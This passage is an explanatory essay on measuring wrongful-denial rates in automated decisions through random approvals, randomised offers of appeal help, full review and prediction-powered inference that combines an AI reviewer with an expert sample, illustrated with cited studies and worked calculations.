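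For example, a company that was about to block 10,000 payments could let a random 500 of them through. If 250 turned out to be legitimate, it could estimate that half of the 10,000 were legitimate, give or take four percentage points. To limit its losses, it might let through 10% of the borderline payments but only 1% of the riskiest. In its estimate, it would then count each borderline payment it let through 10 times and each of the riskiest 100 times.

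An error rate of 50% among blocked payments is plausible. According to Stripe's *How we built it*, its fraud detection system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments, and about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. At those rates, a million attempted payments would include 1,000 fraudulent ones, and Stripe would wrongly block 999 of the legitimate ones. Even if the system caught every fraud, about half of the blocked payments would be legitimate.

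A South African lender encouraged its loan officers to approve randomly selected applications from a group it had rejected, according to *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2010). Innovations for Poverty Action's *Small Consumer Loans for the Working Poor in South Africa* describes this group as a sample of 787 applicants whom the officers did not consider egregiously uncreditworthy.

J-PAL's *Small Individual Loans and Mental Health in South Africa* reports that the loans were profitable, though less so than loans to more creditworthy applicants. By its own commercial standard, the lender had been turning away some good customers. But that standard was easy to meet, because the lender charged new borrowers about 200% a year and could make money even if many defaulted.

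The officers also kept some control over who got a loan. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Evaluation of Impacts of Access to Credit and Loan Size* reports that only 53% of the applicants selected for a "second look" received a loan. The profits therefore come from the applicants the officers were willing to approve, and the others might have repaid less often.

Randomly granting requests is easier to justify than randomly denying them, but an approval can also do harm. J-PAL reports that the South African applicants' perceived stress increased. A platform that randomly left up suspected threats would be experimenting on the people threatened without their consent. A welfare agency could at least promise not to reclaim money it paid as part of a test.

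Deployers can exclude the most dangerous cases, but then they learn nothing about errors in those cases. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* obtains exact answers by assuming "strict overlap", which means that every kind of case has some real chance of producing an observed outcome. Any category that a deployer always denies violates this assumption.

Random approval is also less useful for checking whether someone was entitled to something. If an insurer pays for a back scan it meant to refuse, the scan may show whether the patient had a serious problem, but not whether the policy covered the scan.

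### Randomly offering help with appeals

A deployer or charity can offer help with appeals to a random half of the people who receive denials. The other half can still appeal on their own. Because the split is random, the two groups should have about the same share of wrongful denials. Suppose the results are as follows.

| | No help | Help offered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denials appealed | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
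| Denials reversed | 8% | 20% | 12 points |

Help adds 20 appeals and 12 reversals per 100 denials, so 60% of the added appeals succeed. These appeals come from people who would not otherwise have appealed, so their results are evidence about *q*, the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the 60% is about nine percentage points.

The calculation assumes that the offer doesn't discourage anyone from appealing and doesn't change the results for people who would have appealed anyway. It also assumes that reviewers judge cases in both groups the same way. To treat the 60% as an error rate, we must also assume that reviewers reverse all the wrongful denials they see and no correct ones.

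Even then, 70% of the people offered help don't appeal. The error rate among all denials could be anywhere from 20%, if none of these people's denials was wrong, to 90%, if all were. Without the experiment, the range would have been 8% to 98%. If we assume that the remaining denials are wrong no more often than the ones people appealed because of the offer, the upper limit falls to 62% (20% + 0.7 × 60%). This assumption is plausible if people with stronger cases are easier to persuade to appeal. It could fail if the people who ignore the offer are too ill or confused to recognise a mistake.

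*Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (Greiner and Pattanayak, 2012) tested whether help changes the outcome of existing appeals. It studied 207 people in Massachusetts who had asked a Harvard student legal clinic for help with unemployment benefit appeals. Some were appealing a denial, and others were defending an award that an employer had appealed. The clinic offered to represent a randomly chosen group. About 76% of those offered representation won, compared with 72% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The offer also delayed decisions by around two weeks.

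The study provides no evidence about people who don't appeal, but its results can be used to test one assumption behind the 60%, that help doesn't change the success rate of existing appeals. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of an offer of help runs from a six-point fall in the success rate to a 16-point rise. If help raised the success rate of existing appeals from 80% to 96%, those appeals would account for 1.6 of the 12 extra reversals, and only 52% of the added appeals would have succeeded.

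People who look for help may also have unusually strong cases. Among the clinic's callers who were appealing a denial, 65% of those without an offer won, while claimants across Massachusetts won about 47% of the appeals they brought in 2009.

The Dallas property tax study by Nathan and colleagues comes closer to measuring unchallenged errors. The county estimates each home's value with statistical models, and owners who think the estimate is too high can protest for free. The researchers sent letters explaining how to protest to randomly chosen owners. Some letters also contained a ready-made argument, based on a similar house nearby that had sold for less.

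| | No letter | Effect of letter with an argument |
|---|---|---|
| Owners who protested | 8.67% | +3.51 points |
| Owners who protested and won | 6.76% | +2.62 points |
| Success rate | 78% | 75% of added protests |

The added protests succeeded almost as often as the ones owners filed without a letter. In this group, much weaker cases were apparently not the reason people didn't protest on their own. The letter that only explained the procedure also increased protests, by 1.79 points.

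The 75% probably overstates how often other unchallenged valuations were too high. The researchers selected homes for which they could find a cheaper comparable sale, so these owners had an argument for a lower valuation. The letter may also have helped people who would have protested anyway. If it raised their success rate from 78% to 82%, only about 65% of the protests it prompted succeeded. A successful protest also doesn't prove that the county made a mistake. The study found that owners protested even when the county had valued their homes below Redfin's estimate, and local officials believed that many were really complaining about high taxes.

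About 88% of owners who received the letter with the argument still didn't protest, so the experiment hardly narrows the range of possible error rates among all the valuations. It does provide some information about the owners who were easiest to persuade.

AI assistants could lead more people to appeal. Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026), in *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, recruited 645 Dallas households and gave them a website with instructions and evidence for an appeal. A random half also got an AI chatbot, which raised the share who appealed without a human agent from 41.4% to 50.5%. To learn about errors from this, we would need to know how often the added appeals succeeded. These households were also unusually interested in appealing, since over 40% did so without the chatbot.

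The increase was smaller among less-advantaged households, which gives some support to the worry that AI tools mainly help people who already find it easier to complain. An experiment that relied on a chatbot could therefore reveal little about errors affecting people who don't use one.

### Reviewing every denial automatically

If an independent reviewer examined every denial, nobody would have to appeal. In the earlier formula, *a* would be 1 and the term for unappealed decisions would disappear:

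error rate = *rs* + (1 − *r*)*m*

As before, *r* is the overturn rate, *s* is the share of reversals that correct real errors, and *m* is the share of upheld denials that are wrong. The reviewers' accuracy is then the only thing left to measure.

Michigan's review of all 62,784 unappealed fraud findings came close to this design, although the agency used its own staff. Medicare Advantage's automatic referral does not come close, because it happens only after someone appeals.

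Automatic review is an expensive way to measure accuracy. At $200 a file, reviewing all 10,000 of the invented insurer's denials would cost $2 million, while a random sample of 400 would cost $80,000 and estimate the error rate to within about four percentage points. However, the full review could also correct all 2,000 wrongful denials for $1,000 each, which is good value if the denied care is a $10,000 treatment but not if it is a $100 blood test.

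Reviewers may also miss errors that an appeal would expose, because the patient hasn't explained what is wrong with the decision. In Michigan, 15% of the reversals in partly automated cases followed new information from the claimant. An automatic review should therefore invite people to add evidence, even though some will not reply.

### Combining an AI reviewer with a small sample

An AI reviewer could read all 10,000 denials for far less than human experts would charge, but it would make its own mistakes. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to combine a model's judgements on many cases with correct answers for a few. The method produces valid confidence intervals without assuming anything about how the model works.

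For an error rate, the estimate has two parts, as *PERRY* (2025) sets out for averages in general:

error rate = AI's rate for all denials + (experts' rate − AI's rate) in the sample

Suppose the AI judges 22% of all the denials to be wrong. Experts then review a random sample of 400 and find 84 errors, or 21%. The AI had flagged 92 of the same files, or 23%. The estimated error rate is 22% + (21% − 23%), or 20%. The correction allows for the AI's tendency to flag too many denials. It also allows for chance differences in the sample, which seems to have contained slightly more errors than usual, since the AI flagged 23% of it but 22% of all denials.

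The gain in precision depends on how often the AI and the experts disagree. In this sample, the AI missed 16 of the experts' errors and flagged 24 denials that they thought were right, so it disagreed with them on 10% of files. To find the variance of the estimate, we take the share of disagreements, subtract the square of the difference between the two rates and divide by the sample size:

(0.10 − 0.02²)/400 = 0.000249

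The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance, or 3.1 percentage points. The experts' reviews alone would give a variance of 0.21 × 0.79/400, or 0.000415, and a margin of 4.0 points. Using the AI reduces the variance by 40%.

A poor AI reviewer can make the estimate worse. The next table assumes that experts find 20% of the 400 sampled denials wrong, and that the AI misses one wrong denial for every correct denial it flags.

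| Files on which AI and experts disagree | Margin of error | Files needed for the same margin without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | ± 2.2 points | 1,280 |
| 10% | ± 3.1 points | 640 |
| 16% | ± 3.9 points | 400 |
| 30% | ± 5.4 points | 213 |

Using an AI that disagreed with the experts on 30% of files would have the same effect as discarding almost half of the experts' work. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the AI's rates by a weight chosen from the data. A weight of one gives the original method, and a weight of zero leaves the AI out. In the example with 84 errors, the best weight is about 0.69, which gives an estimate of 20.3% with a margin of 2.8 points.

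The experts' files must be a random sample of the denials the AI judged. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), which applies the method to simulated survey answers, states the corresponding assumption that both sets of cases come from the same population. An insurer therefore can't save money by using appealed denials as its sample, because the AI's mistakes on those files may differ from its mistakes on the rest. The AI also must not have trained on the sampled files, or it would look more accurate on them than it is on the rest.

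Appeal results can still reduce the work if auditors keep them separate. If people appealed 18% of denials and the auditors accept those results, they need to sample only the other 82%, so the uncertainty applies to a smaller group. With a sample of 400 files from that group and an error rate of about 20%, the margin of error for all denials falls from 3.9 percentage points to 3.2. If people appealed only 1% of denials, the gain would be negligible.

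### Errors that the AI reviewer shares

If an insurer uses similar models to deny claims and to review the denials, the second could repeat the first one's mistakes. Suppose the reviewing model flags only 20% of wrongful denials and 2% of correct ones. If the true error rate is 20%, it will flag 5.6% of all denials. Correcting that figure with the experts' sample would bring the estimate back to about 20%, but the margin of error would be 3.9 points, no better than without the AI. An AI reviewer that shares the original software's errors adds little precision, but the estimate remains sound as long as the experts judge correctly.

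Errors that the AI shares with the experts are more dangerous. If a quarter of the wrongful denials happened because a doctor's letter never reached the insurer, the AI and the experts may both read the incomplete file and conclude that those denials were right. The audit would then report an error rate of about 15% instead of 20%. Adding the AI's judgements would narrow the confidence interval around 15% without correcting the underestimate.

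Experts who see the AI's verdict before reading the file may also accept it in doubtful cases, which reduces the disagreements and makes the estimate look more precise. Auditors should hide the AI's verdict until the experts have recorded their own. The auditors could also spend some of the money the AI saves on contacting patients and doctors in the sample, since neither the AI nor the experts can find a missing letter by rereading the file.
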